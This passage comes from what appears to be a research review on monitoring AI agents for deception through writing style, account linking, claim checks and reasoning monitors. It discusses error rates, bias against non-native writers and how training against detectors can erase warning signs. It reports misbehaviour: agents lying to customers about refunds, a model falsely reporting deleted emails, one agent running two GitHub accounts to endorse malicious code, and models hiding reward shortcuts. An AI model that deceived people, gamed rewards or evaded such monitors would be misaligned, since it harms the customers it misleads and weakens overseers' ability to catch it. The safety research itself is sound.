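Millions of people use the same few models, so messages from unconnected people share much of the style that a classifier detects. Suppose a maintainer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the same agent runs two accounts, then learns that Claude wrote the messages from both. If a third of honest contributors also write with Claude, this match is three times as likely if one agent runs both accounts as it is if the accounts are unconnected. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises only to about 3 percent.

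The classifier may also name the wrong model, because one model's text can look like another's. Ko and colleagues tested a version whose only options were GPT, Claude and Gemini on texts by other companies' models. It matched about 85 percent of texts by the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2 to Claude, and 91 percent of texts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. These figures don't show that one company trained its model on another's outputs, because the classifier had to choose the closest of the three.

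Knowing that a machine wrote a message is still useful when the question is whether the supposed writer is human. Ko and colleagues' program distinguished machine text from human text almost perfectly on their benchmark. If it flagged Dana's message, the auditor would have a reason to call the depot. But a real Dana might have used a chatbot to tidy her English, so the flag alone wouldn't prove that she doesn't exist.

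To link accounts to one agent, a monitor needs stylistic features that differ between agents built on the same model. An agent's instructions and its memory of earlier work might create such differences. In tests by Milička and colleagues, a long system prompt noticeably shifted GPT-3.5's style, so a company's instructions could leave a common trace in everything its agent writes. But the instructions for each persona might equally hide that trace, and if the company runs a thousand copies of the agent, all of them would share the trace.

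Cases involving human writers depend on writing habits that few other suspects share. Grieve describes one in which police suspected that an adult man had sent text messages from a teenage girl's phone. The messages were very short, but the linguist Malcolm Coulthard compared small choices, such as "to u" or "2u", and found them more consistent with the man's style than with the girl's. Nobody has shown that two agents running on the same model differ in this way.

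### An experiment with several accounts

Researchers could settle the question in a simulated software project. They would build several agents on each of several models, giving each agent its own instructions and memory. Each agent would post from three accounts with different invented identities. Human volunteers would post too, some with help from a model. Everyone would discuss the same code changes, so that the topic would not help identify the author, in messages of 30 to 100 words. Agents on every model would play the same range of characters.

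The most important comparison is between pairs of accounts run by the same agent and pairs run by different agents on the same model. If both kinds of pair are equally similar in style, style can identify the model at best. Comparing accounts on different models would show whether style can identify even the model, and comparing accounts of different people would provide the human baseline that *LLMpedia* lacks. The researchers should also vary the number of messages per account, because the frequency of "but" is almost meaningless in one 50-word message but may be informative across 40 such messages.

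A classifier for linking accounts would have to handle agents and characters that were not in its training data. Researchers would set its threshold on honest pairs, for example so that it wrongly linked one pair in 1,000, and then count how many real links it found. That error rate would be too high for searching a whole website, since 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs and the classifier would wrongly link about 500 of them. It could be low enough for a maintainer comparing only two accounts, one that submitted a change and one that vouched for it.

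## Whether deceptive shifts can be told from helpful ones

Even a monitor that knows the same agent wrote two messages has to work out why they sound different. If deception detectably affects style, a shift meant to deceive should look different from one meant to help the reader. Otherwise, the monitor will need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Separating the goal from the reader

An experiment can isolate the part of a shift that depends on the agent's goal. Let s(a, g) be the average style score of messages to reader a under goal g. The score could be any measure of wording, such as hedges ("possibly", "it seems") per 100 words. The experimenter picks two readers, a₁ and a₂, and runs the agent with the goal (g₁) and without it (g₀). The goal-related part of the shift is

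[s(a₁, g₁) − s(a₂, g₁)] − [s(a₁, g₀) − s(a₂, g₀)]

Suppose the pump company's software has lost an order, and the agent writes to the customer and the engineer, with and without an instruction to keep refunds low. The scores below are invented and show the number of hedges per 100 words.

| | Customer | Engineer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to keep refunds low | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| No such instruction | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

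The agent hedges more to the customer even without the instruction, so 1.0 of the 2.1 difference is ordinary adaptation. The remaining 1.1 is related to the goal.

This result would show that the goal matters, but not that the agent is deceiving anyone. The agent might be keeping refunds low by honestly offering credit that is worth more, and an honest offer like "you might prefer credit" also contains a hedge. A result of zero wouldn't rule out deception either, because the agent could falsely blame the snow in the same tone it would have used to admit the fault.

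The missing factor is whether a false belief would serve the goal, which the experimenter can vary while keeping the goal and the readers the same. In one version, snow delayed the pump, so the agent can avoid the refund by telling the truth. In the other, the software lost the order, so the agent can avoid the refund only if the customer believes something false. If the goal-related part of the shift is 0.7 in the first version and 1.1 in the second, the 0.4 difference depends on the incentive to deceive.

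Even that 0.4 might come from honest messages, since an agent that admits a costly fault may hedge because the news is unwelcome. The experimenter would have to sort the messages by whether the agent admitted the fault to the customer or lied about it, then check which group contains the extra hedges.

### Experiments that use part of the formula

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, came closest to this design. They had 15 models play customer assistants in 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. They recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then made the other option the company's goal. Each customer disclosed either a vulnerability ("Money is extremely tight for me right now") or its opposite ("Money is not an issue for me right now"). Two other models judged whether the reply used this disclosure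 to push the company's option. The researchers then did the same subtraction as above, using the share of exploitative replies instead of a style score.

Across nine open models, giving the assistant a goal raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for customers with plenty, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite pattern on money, with the goal raising exploitation by 6.7 points more for customers with plenty. When told to sell a $120 seat selection, it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy it.

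This is good evidence that a hidden goal can change how a model treats particular readers. It is weaker evidence about deception because the judges did not check whether the replies created false beliefs. For example, one assistant offered monthly payments to a customer who was short of money. This met the study's definition of exploitative, but the offer could have been true.

Jiang and colleagues also found that wording alone indicated whether the assistant had something to sell more reliably than whether it was selling unfairly. A simple classifier that used only single words and word pairs ranked a randomly chosen push towards the company's option above a randomly chosen push the model made without any goal 84 to 87 percent of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing exploitative pushes from ordinary salesmanship, scoring 67 to 70 percent, where guessing would score 50.

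Even the goal was hard to detect when the assistant had instructions to hide it and write like a neutral adviser. More advanced detectors trained on openly pursued goals scored 61 percent on open models and 53 percent on commercial models when the goal was hidden. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the score on commercial models to 84 percent, so the wording still contained some evidence of the goal.

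Other studies vary the reader or the purpose, but not both. The observation experiment by Covas and Hidalgo Toledo changed the audience without giving the agents anything to gain. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) suggests that a user's conversational style affects a model's choice of persuasive techniques much less than the topic and the model itself do.

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) varied the reader and the purpose in separate experiments. When asked for a persuasive message to a man or a woman, all 13 models wrote more warmly and politely to women and more directly to men. In the other experiment, the researchers asked for a message "because" the sender had a certain reason, such as wanting to spend time with a friend, or "pretending that" the sender had it.

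This experiment includes the factor missing from the formula, because a pretended reason serves the sender by creating a false belief. Messages with pretended reasons were more emotional and playful, and less formal, than those with sincere reasons, although some models wrote almost the same way in both cases. But the word "pretending" may itself suggest playfulness. A fairer test would describe the sender's real motive and let the model infer that the stated reason is false.

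### How a weak cue performs when deception is rare

Suppose a style score averages half a standard deviation higher in deceptive messages than in honest ones (d = 0.5), and assume again that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. That difference is about twice the average effect in the pooled studies that used software to analyze human liars' language. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) calls such cues subtle and context-dependent.

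A false-positive rate of 1 percent requires a cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above the average for honest messages. The average for deceptive messages is 0.5 standard deviations closer to the cut-off, so a deceptive message triggers the alarm only if it is 1.83 standard deviations above that average, and 3.4 percent are. When the two averages are d standard deviations apart, the detector catches a share 1 − Φ(2.33 − d) of deceptive messages, with Φ as before.

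| d | Deceptive messages caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1.0 | 9% |
| 2.0 | 37% |
| 3.3 | 83% |

If an agent sends 10,000 messages and 10 are deceptive, the detector with d = 0.5 will catch 0.34 of them on average and raise about 100 false alarms. Checking 100 messages at random would catch only 0.1 on average. So the cue has some value, but the detector would still miss about 97 percent of the deceptive messages.

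A more useful detector might catch half of the deceptive messages and be right in half of its alarms. It would flag five deceptive messages and five of the 9,990 honest ones, a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent. That rate requires a cut-off about 3.3 standard deviations above the honest average. The detector would catch half of the deceptive messages only if their average were at the cut-off, so d must also be about 3.3. The typical classifier of human lies that Loconte and colleagues reviewed had a d of about 1.3.

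### Looking for manipulative intentions

A detector can also assess speakers' intentions instead of counting words. Pi, Becker and Bettison used intent-aware prompting in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025). A language model first summarises what each speaker seems to want, then rereads the conversation with these summaries and decides whether the assistant is manipulating the user.

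Language models played both the assistants and the users in conversations about eight kinds of decision, from choosing lunch to reporting misconduct at work. About a fifth of the assistants had instructions to steer the user towards a choice that contradicted the user's goals. The detector rarely flagged benign cases but missed 73 percent of the manipulative ones. The detailed results contain 15 false positives among 6,520 benign cases (0.2 percent), although the paper's abstract reports zero.

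Pi and colleagues then asked for a manipulation score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no. With a cut-off of 2, the detector missed only 20 percent, but false positives rose to 129, or 2 percent. Nearly half of them came from the question about reporting misconduct, perhaps because an honest adviser answering it also has to discuss retaliation and fear.

At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 conversations were manipulative, the yes-or-no version would catch about three and raise 23 false alarms, while the scoring version would catch eight and raise about 200. The scoring version may do worse on new cases, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the cases they were reporting.

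Assistants that planned their strategy in advance received lower manipulation scores, but simulated users accepted their recommendations more often. After one recommendation, the acceptance rate was 15 percent with planning and 2 percent without. The most effective manipulation may therefore be the hardest to detect. These figures may not hold for real users, and an assistant told to manipulate may do so more crudely than one that manipulates to finish a task.

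### Single messages and whole runs

A monitor can strengthen a weak cue by averaging its scores over a run, meaning everything an agent writes during one task. If every message in the run is deceptive and the scores vary independently, averaging n messages multiplies d by √n. A cue with d = 0.5 would then reach d = 3.3 after 44 messages.

Real runs are unlikely to meet either condition. Messages in one run share a topic and often a reader, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two messages, d cannot exceed 0.5/√0.1, or about 1.6, however long the run is. If only one of 44 independent messages is deceptive, averaging lowers d to 0.5/√44, or 0.08. The monitor could use the highest score in the run instead, but if each honest message had a 1 percent chance of triggering an alarm, 36 percent of honest runs would trigger at least one.

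The classifier in the science-festival game pooled each agent's answers, but human players gained little from longer conversations. *RogueAI* reports that players who asked all eight questions were right 56.4 percent of the time, almost exactly the average for all players. Players seem to have overlooked the classifier's strongest predictor, which was how often an agent answered with a question.

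Whole runs are more valuable as a record of what the agent knew at each point. The AI judge in the tests by Zhang and colleagues records when each piece of evidence became available to the agent. If an action fails at one turn, the judge treats the agent as knowing about the failure only from the next turn. Vague wording about the problem may be honest uncertainty before that point but counts as equivocation afterwards. The judge also notes whether the agent later corrected a misleading statement. *LH-Deception* (2025) gives its auditor the complete history to find inconsistencies that no single turn contains.

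This helps with the pump agent that hedges because it doesn't yet know why a delivery was late. If it writes to the customer at 9:00 and finds the software fault at 10:00, the timing shows that it wasn't hiding the fault, even if its style suggests that it was. A false report can also use the same words as a true one. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of Gmail queries without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

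### Adding claims, identities and actions

A monitor can use Bayes' rule to combine evidence from style, claims and identities. If the signs are independent among honest messages and among deceptive ones, it can multiply their deceptive-to-honest ratios. The style flag with d = 0.5 has a ratio of 3.4, since it flags 3.4 percent of deceptive messages and 1 percent of honest ones. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is deceptive, that a conflict between the message and the agent's records has a ratio of 40, and that a false identity has a ratio of 50.

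| What the monitor finds | Combined ratio | Chance of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Style flag | 3.4 | 0.3% |
| Conflict with records | 40 | 4% |
| Conflict and style flag | 136 | 12% |
| Conflict and false identity | 2,000 | 67% |
| All three | 6,800 | 87% |

The ratios for records and identities are invented, but they show how a cue that is nearly useless alone could help decide a close case. In this example, the stronger evidence still affects the result most. For the GitHub attack, that evidence would be the malicious code and the discovery that one agent controlled both accounts. A monitor with access to the model's activations could add a linear probe's score as another row.

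Multiplying the weights of the signs would overstate the evidence for deception if the signs had a common innocent cause. For example, an agent with a corrupted log may contradict the true records and also hedge because the log makes no sense. The style flag would then add little or no evidence beyond the conflict with the records.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows why a detector needs more than the wording of a reply. They replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite and left the assistant's reply unchanged. In 4,226 cases, the judges considered the reply exploitative after one version of the customer's message but not after the other. A detector given only the reply could do no better than chance, because the reply was the same in both versions. A detector given both messages was right 96.1 percent of the time. Many of the altered exchanges were unnatural, but accuracy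 was still 93.7 percent on those the judges found natural.

False alarms remained a problem even with the context. On a more realistic set in which 9.1 percent of replies were exploitative, the best detector caught 67 percent of the exploitative replies, and about a third of its alarms were wrong. If only 10 replies in 10,000 were exploitative, the detector would catch about seven of them at the same settings and raise about 355 false alarms. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more exploitative replies.

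The audit by Cai and colleagues counts hedging, jargon and euphemism against an agent only where they obscure a particular fact that the agent had. For example, "possibly" would be suspicious in a sentence about an order the agent knew was lost, but not in a weather forecast.

### Who gets the false alarms

A low average false-positive rate can hide a much higher one for some readers. Suppose the pump agent uses short sentences and common words for customers who are still learning English, and this raises the style scores of honest messages to them by half a standard deviation. The cut-off that flags 1 percent of honest messages to other customers would flag 3.4 percent of honest messages to these customers, the same rate at which it flags lies to everyone else. If the operator reacts by telling the agent to stop simplifying, these customers will get messages they can't follow.

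There is little direct evidence about bias in deception detectors, but programs that try to detect AI-written text have a similar problem. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which seven such programs wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of English essays by Chinese students as AI-written, and 5.1 percent of essays by American pupils. One explanation is that a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, as AI text often is. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the programs flagged the American essays more often after their word choice was simplified. An agent makes much the same change when it simplifies its English for a reader.

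Al Ali and colleagues, however, found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech, whose grammatical errors made their text less predictable. Register mattered far more in one of their tests, where a simple detector trained on news, fiction and non-fiction wrongly flagged 8.7 percent of the non-native essays and 80.2 percent of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT existed.

When a detector flags one group of writers more often than another, the cause could be their style or their subject matter. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing the same academic manuscripts by non-native writers before and after professional editing, which left the content unchanged. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT's wide adoption, the false-positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7 to 7.6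 percent and raised another's from 19.9 to 27.3 percent. An operator therefore can't predict which style a detector is biased against without testing that detector.

Detectors may misjudge short messages more often. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells detection software, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Many of an agent's messages are shorter than that. The evidence that detectors also misjudge autistic writers is still anecdotal.

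A deception detector that treated warmth as a sign of deception would probably flag more messages to women, given Pauli and colleagues' findings. One that looked for unusual grammar could flag an agent for answering customers in their own dialect. The operator could use only honest messages to set a separate cut-off for each group, but the monitor would then have to identify each message's group. That may be difficult to automate, because *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that language models struggle to identify dialects with non-standard grammar.

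Bias in detectors can also leave some people less protected. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained missed 28.6 percent of exploitative replies to customers short of money, compared with 10.4 percent for customers with plenty. The researchers suggest that sympathetic and exploitative replies use many of the same words. A mention of money worries may be meant to comfort the customer or to pressure them.

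### The labelled data that would settle the question

Researchers need honest and deceptive messages from the same agent, to the same kinds of reader, with the same goal. The honest messages should include some in which the agent persuades with true statements, doesn't know the answer or has to report bad news. Without these, a classifier could succeed by detecting persuasion, uncertainty or bad news instead of deception. Readers should include second-language learners and speakers of several dialects.

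Researchers must label messages as deceptive or honest without relying on style, or the test will be circular. Smith and colleagues point out that when a model only talks, two contradictory statements don't reveal which one it treats as true. An agent's actions can help show this. If an agent reschedules a lost order and then tells the customer that snow stopped the van, the rescheduling is evidence that it had information about the real cause of the delay. Researchers could also use the agent's chain of thought, but they would miss any deception that it doesn't write out there.

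Telling deceptive shifts from helpful ones also requires finding out what the reader came to believe. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure called belief misalignment, which compares a listener's beliefs with the facts after each deceptive message. User complaints would be a poor substitute for measuring beliefs. In a test of a warning tool, *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that 80 percent of 150 participants flagged none of the manipulative messages they received.

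The set of honest messages used to test a detector has to be large. If the detector raises no false alarms on n honest messages, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.05 percent therefore takes about 6,000 honest messages with no false alarms, and showing it for each group of readers takes about 6,000 per group.

The decisive test would run the classifier on goals and readers that were not in its training data. If the classifier could still tell lies from honest messages written under the same goal, style would contain evidence of deception itself. If it could only tell agents with a goal from agents without one, a monitor could use style to identify agents with something to gain, but would still have to check their claims against the facts to detect lies.

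## Whether the signal lasts once models are trained against it

A classifier that passed this test might still fail on the next version of the same model. If developers penalise a model whenever its messages look deceptive, the model may learn to deceive without looking deceptive. The four views also disagree on a third point, whether a sign of deception can survive such training. The risk is greatest for the view that deception shows in writing style, because a model can change its wording without changing anything else it does. By contrast, a false claim about a delivery conflicts with the company's logs however the agent words it.

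### How a penalty can remove the sign and leave the conduct

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the pump company trains its agent this way and gives it 10 points for avoiding a refund. The agent's lies often contain a hedge such as "it seems", so the company deducts 4 points for any message with a hedge. An honest message that grants the refund scores 0, a hedged lie scores 6, and a lie without a hedge scores 10. Raising the deduction to 20 would make a hedged lie score lower than an honest message, but a lie without a hedge would still score 10.

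The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up either lying or hedging. Which it gives up depends partly on its existing habits, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. An agent that always hedges when it lies may learn to be honest, but one that occasionally lies without hedging will probably learn to do so more often. The penalty also applies when an agent honestly admits that it doesn't yet know why a pump is late. Penalising the lies themselves would work better, but the company can do that only where it can check the facts, and there it has little need to use hedging as a sign of deception.

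Developers can also apply this pressure without a training penalty, through their choice of which version to release. A company that tests ten versions of its agent and releases the one that triggers the fewest alarms may be choosing the most honest version or the one whose lies are hardest to detect.

### Google's accidental experiment

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

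*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61 percent refers to how often shortcut-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would therefore have shown a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

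In a comparable run without the reasoning visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, since models can learn shortcuts from ordinary training.

The result applies to register only by analogy, because Google studied reasoning and solutions, not the register of messages to readers. The problem may be worse for register. Developers can leave a model's reasoning ungraded, and Google's policy is not to penalise its content, but they can't leave the wording of messages ungraded because users and graders judge it. However, a message always has some style for a monitor to examine, even though a model can leave a subject out of its reasoning altogether.

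### Signs that fade without a penalty

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that a sign of misbehaviour can become unreliable even when nobody penalises it. They trained three open models on three tasks with faulty rewards. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but training rewarded only answers that exceeded it. After training, the models exploited the faulty reward 87 percent of the time on average across the tasks, compared with 5 percent for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18 percent of these cases. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times the permitted length, although the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit.

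Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models reasoned mainly about what was in the prompt while still learning to produce whatever earned the reward. In the same way, a pump company's agent rewarded for avoiding refunds could become evasive with customers while still planning, in its reasoning, to serve them well.

Recent commercial models are also harder to monitor through their reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models. Google called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, though it still considered the reasoning legible and informative. These changes may have causes other than training against monitors. For example, GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which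 leaves a monitor less to read.

### How much accuracy stylometry loses

Research on altered text gives some idea of how fragile stylistic evidence is. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no list of candidates and no internet access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55 percent of about 15,000 unpublished reviews of conference papers. The researchers also had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide their authors' style, then asked Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 who had written the originals.

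| Texts | Authors named before rewriting | Authors named after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews (Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) | 41% | 15–16% |
| Public peer reviews (both models) | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments (Opus 5.5) | 17% | 10% |
| Stories (Gemini 4 Argon) | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers (Opus 5.5) | 35% | 31% |

Stories and papers lost the least recognisability after rewriting, probably because their content reveals so much about who wrote them. In a separate test, Opus 5.5 saw only the titles and abstracts of 34 papers and was asked only who worked on the problem. It named at least one author for 53 percent of the papers. Well-known writers also stayed recognisable. Opus 5.5 correctly named the writer for 32 of 34 stories by people it rated as very familiar, and for 27 or 28 after rewriting.

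Methods that rely on style alone do worse. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), language models revised personal narratives, and a program tried to match each revised text to its original by features such as letter sequences and word length. It failed for more than 85 percent of the texts, even with the model whose revisions were easiest to match. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) cut the accuracy of authorship attribution on blogs and reviews, measured by F-score, by 60 to 70 percent.

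Accuracy losses vary more widely for altered text by language models. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) reports that a classifier lost between 0.6 and 17 percent of its accuracy in identifying which model had written a text, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. With one kind, accuracy tended to fall most for the models that were easiest to identify at first. The models were old ones, such as GPT-3.5, so the exact figures matter less than the spread.

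In all these studies, the text was altered after it was written. None of them measured the effect of training a model against a detector, which could be larger because the model would get feedback on the features that detector uses.

### Writing under suspicion of a test

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, as AISI feared with the newer models in the GitHub replays. We don't yet know whether its register changes too. The observation experiment by Covas and Hidalgo Toledo comes closest to answering this, but its agents had nothing to conceal.

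Even a small change of register could bias the data used to build a detector. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 50 of 100 runs. It is honest in those 50 and lies in 25 of the others. The agent then suspects a test in two thirds of the honest runs and in none of the dishonest ones. If suspicion makes it write more formally, a classifier could score well by treating informality as a sign of lying. In ordinary use, where the agent rarely suspects a test, that classifier would flag many honest messages.

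Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing lies only with honest messages from runs with the same level of suspicion. They would have to judge suspicion partly from the model's written reasoning, which may leave some of it out. Anthropic treats written reasoning cautiously for a similar reason when judging misconduct, and also looks at how the behaviour changes in closely related runs. The same approach could work for register, by changing only the cues that suggest a test and measuring whether the wording shifts.

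### Why some signs may last

Supporters of monitoring can reply that these failures are a reason to keep monitors out of training, and that a sign can stay informative if nobody optimises against it. The steady rate of mentions in Google's comparison run supports this reply. So does OpenAI's statement, reported by Davies and Bearman, that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face if the monitor had been running.

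Keeping a monitor separate means using its alarms to start investigations but never to calculate rewards. If an alarm leads the pump company to a lie, the company should correct whatever rewarded lying, such as the 10 points for avoiding a refund. It could also keep a second monitor in reserve, with different cues, and leave it out of decisions about training or release. If the main monitor raised fewer alarms while the reserve monitor didn't, the agent would probably have learned to avoid the main monitor's cues. Separation doesn't guarantee that the signal will last, as the experiments by Yan and Hewitt show.

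Lost signs may also be partly recoverable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and to conceal this in its reasoning. They then rewarded reasoning that made the model's output easier to predict. The reward for each output depends on this ratio:

probability of the output after its own reasoning / average probability of the output after all the reasoning sampled for the same task

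If a program has a probability of 0.4 after its own reasoning and 0.1 on average, the ratio is 4. The reward is the logarithm of this ratio, divided by the output's length, so here it is positive. If the reasoning is so vague that it would fit any program equally well, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor, so the model gets no feedback on how to evade one.

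The model can earn this reward by disclosing its cheating or by changing its reasoning and behaviour, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. Either could help a monitor, whereas a model can also avoid a penalty on the sign by concealing its cheating. After the training, a monitor caught 37.4 percent of the cheating, up from 1.4 percent, while its false-positive rate rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. When longer reasoning was rewarded instead, the monitor caught just 3.9 percent. Even with the first reward, the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the cheating, and the method has no direct equivalent for a monitor that sees only messages.

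#### Signs that are costly to drop

Some signs are harder to remove than others, but a model can learn to match any feature that its training rewards. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that traditional stylometry relies on subtle habits that are difficult to imitate on purpose. This may be true of people, but Opus 5.5 can already imitate some individuals. When Desai and colleagues had it imitate Reddit users whom it knew well and could identify from their real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitated comments to the intended user in 45 percent of cases.

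A better candidate is a set of conflicting demands. An agent that runs several false identities has to keep every pair of them distinct, and k identities make k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so three identities make 3 pairs and ten make 45. Yet all the identities have to serve the same aim. Mythos 5's second GitHub account was useful only because it endorsed the code from the first. Withholding the endorsement would have removed that connection, but also the benefit of having a second account.

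A sign of deception will probably last longer if the agent can't drop it without giving up some of what it gains from deceiving people. A monitor could therefore look for accounts that seem unrelated but repeatedly support the same claims. Honest colleagues do this too, so the pattern would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove deception. It is also unclear how hard it is for models to keep many identities apart.

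### Repeating the measurements

Signs can also change between model versions for reasons unrelated to detection. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 attributed 93 percent of texts by Kimi K2.5 to its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot, and 77 percent of texts by K2.6. But it attributed nearly all texts by the next version, K3, to Claude. The researchers consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot had trained its models on Claude's outputs.

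To find out why a deception detector stops working, researchers would have to run the same tests on each generation of a model. They would apply the old detector unchanged, train a new one on fresh examples, and use the agent's records to measure how often it lied.

| Old detector | New detector | Rate of lying | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches a smaller share of lies | Works well | Unchanged | The signs have changed |
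| Catches a smaller share of lies | Also works badly | Unchanged | The signs have faded |
| Catches the same share of lies | Works well | Lower | The model lies less |

Without the third measurement, a fall in alarms could mean any of these.

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly report five indicators of how well outsiders can monitor a model's reasoning. Two would be just as useful for register: the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses, and how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as checking actions. For register, the second would measure how much style adds to a check of claims against records. No leading developer reports all five, though each has appeared in at least one company's reports. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test open so that developers can use the best methods available and have less scope for gaming. But a trend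 is hard to interpret if the test changes every year, so at least one test should stay fixed, and developers should not see its contents.

Repeated measurements would show when a sign faded but not which part of training was responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. To test register directly, researchers could train two copies of one model identically, except that only one copy is penalized for triggering a style detector. If the penalized copy lied as often as the other but triggered fewer alarms, the penalty would have weakened only the sign. If it lied less, and the detector still caught the same share of the remaining lies, the penalty would have reduced lying and left the sign intact.
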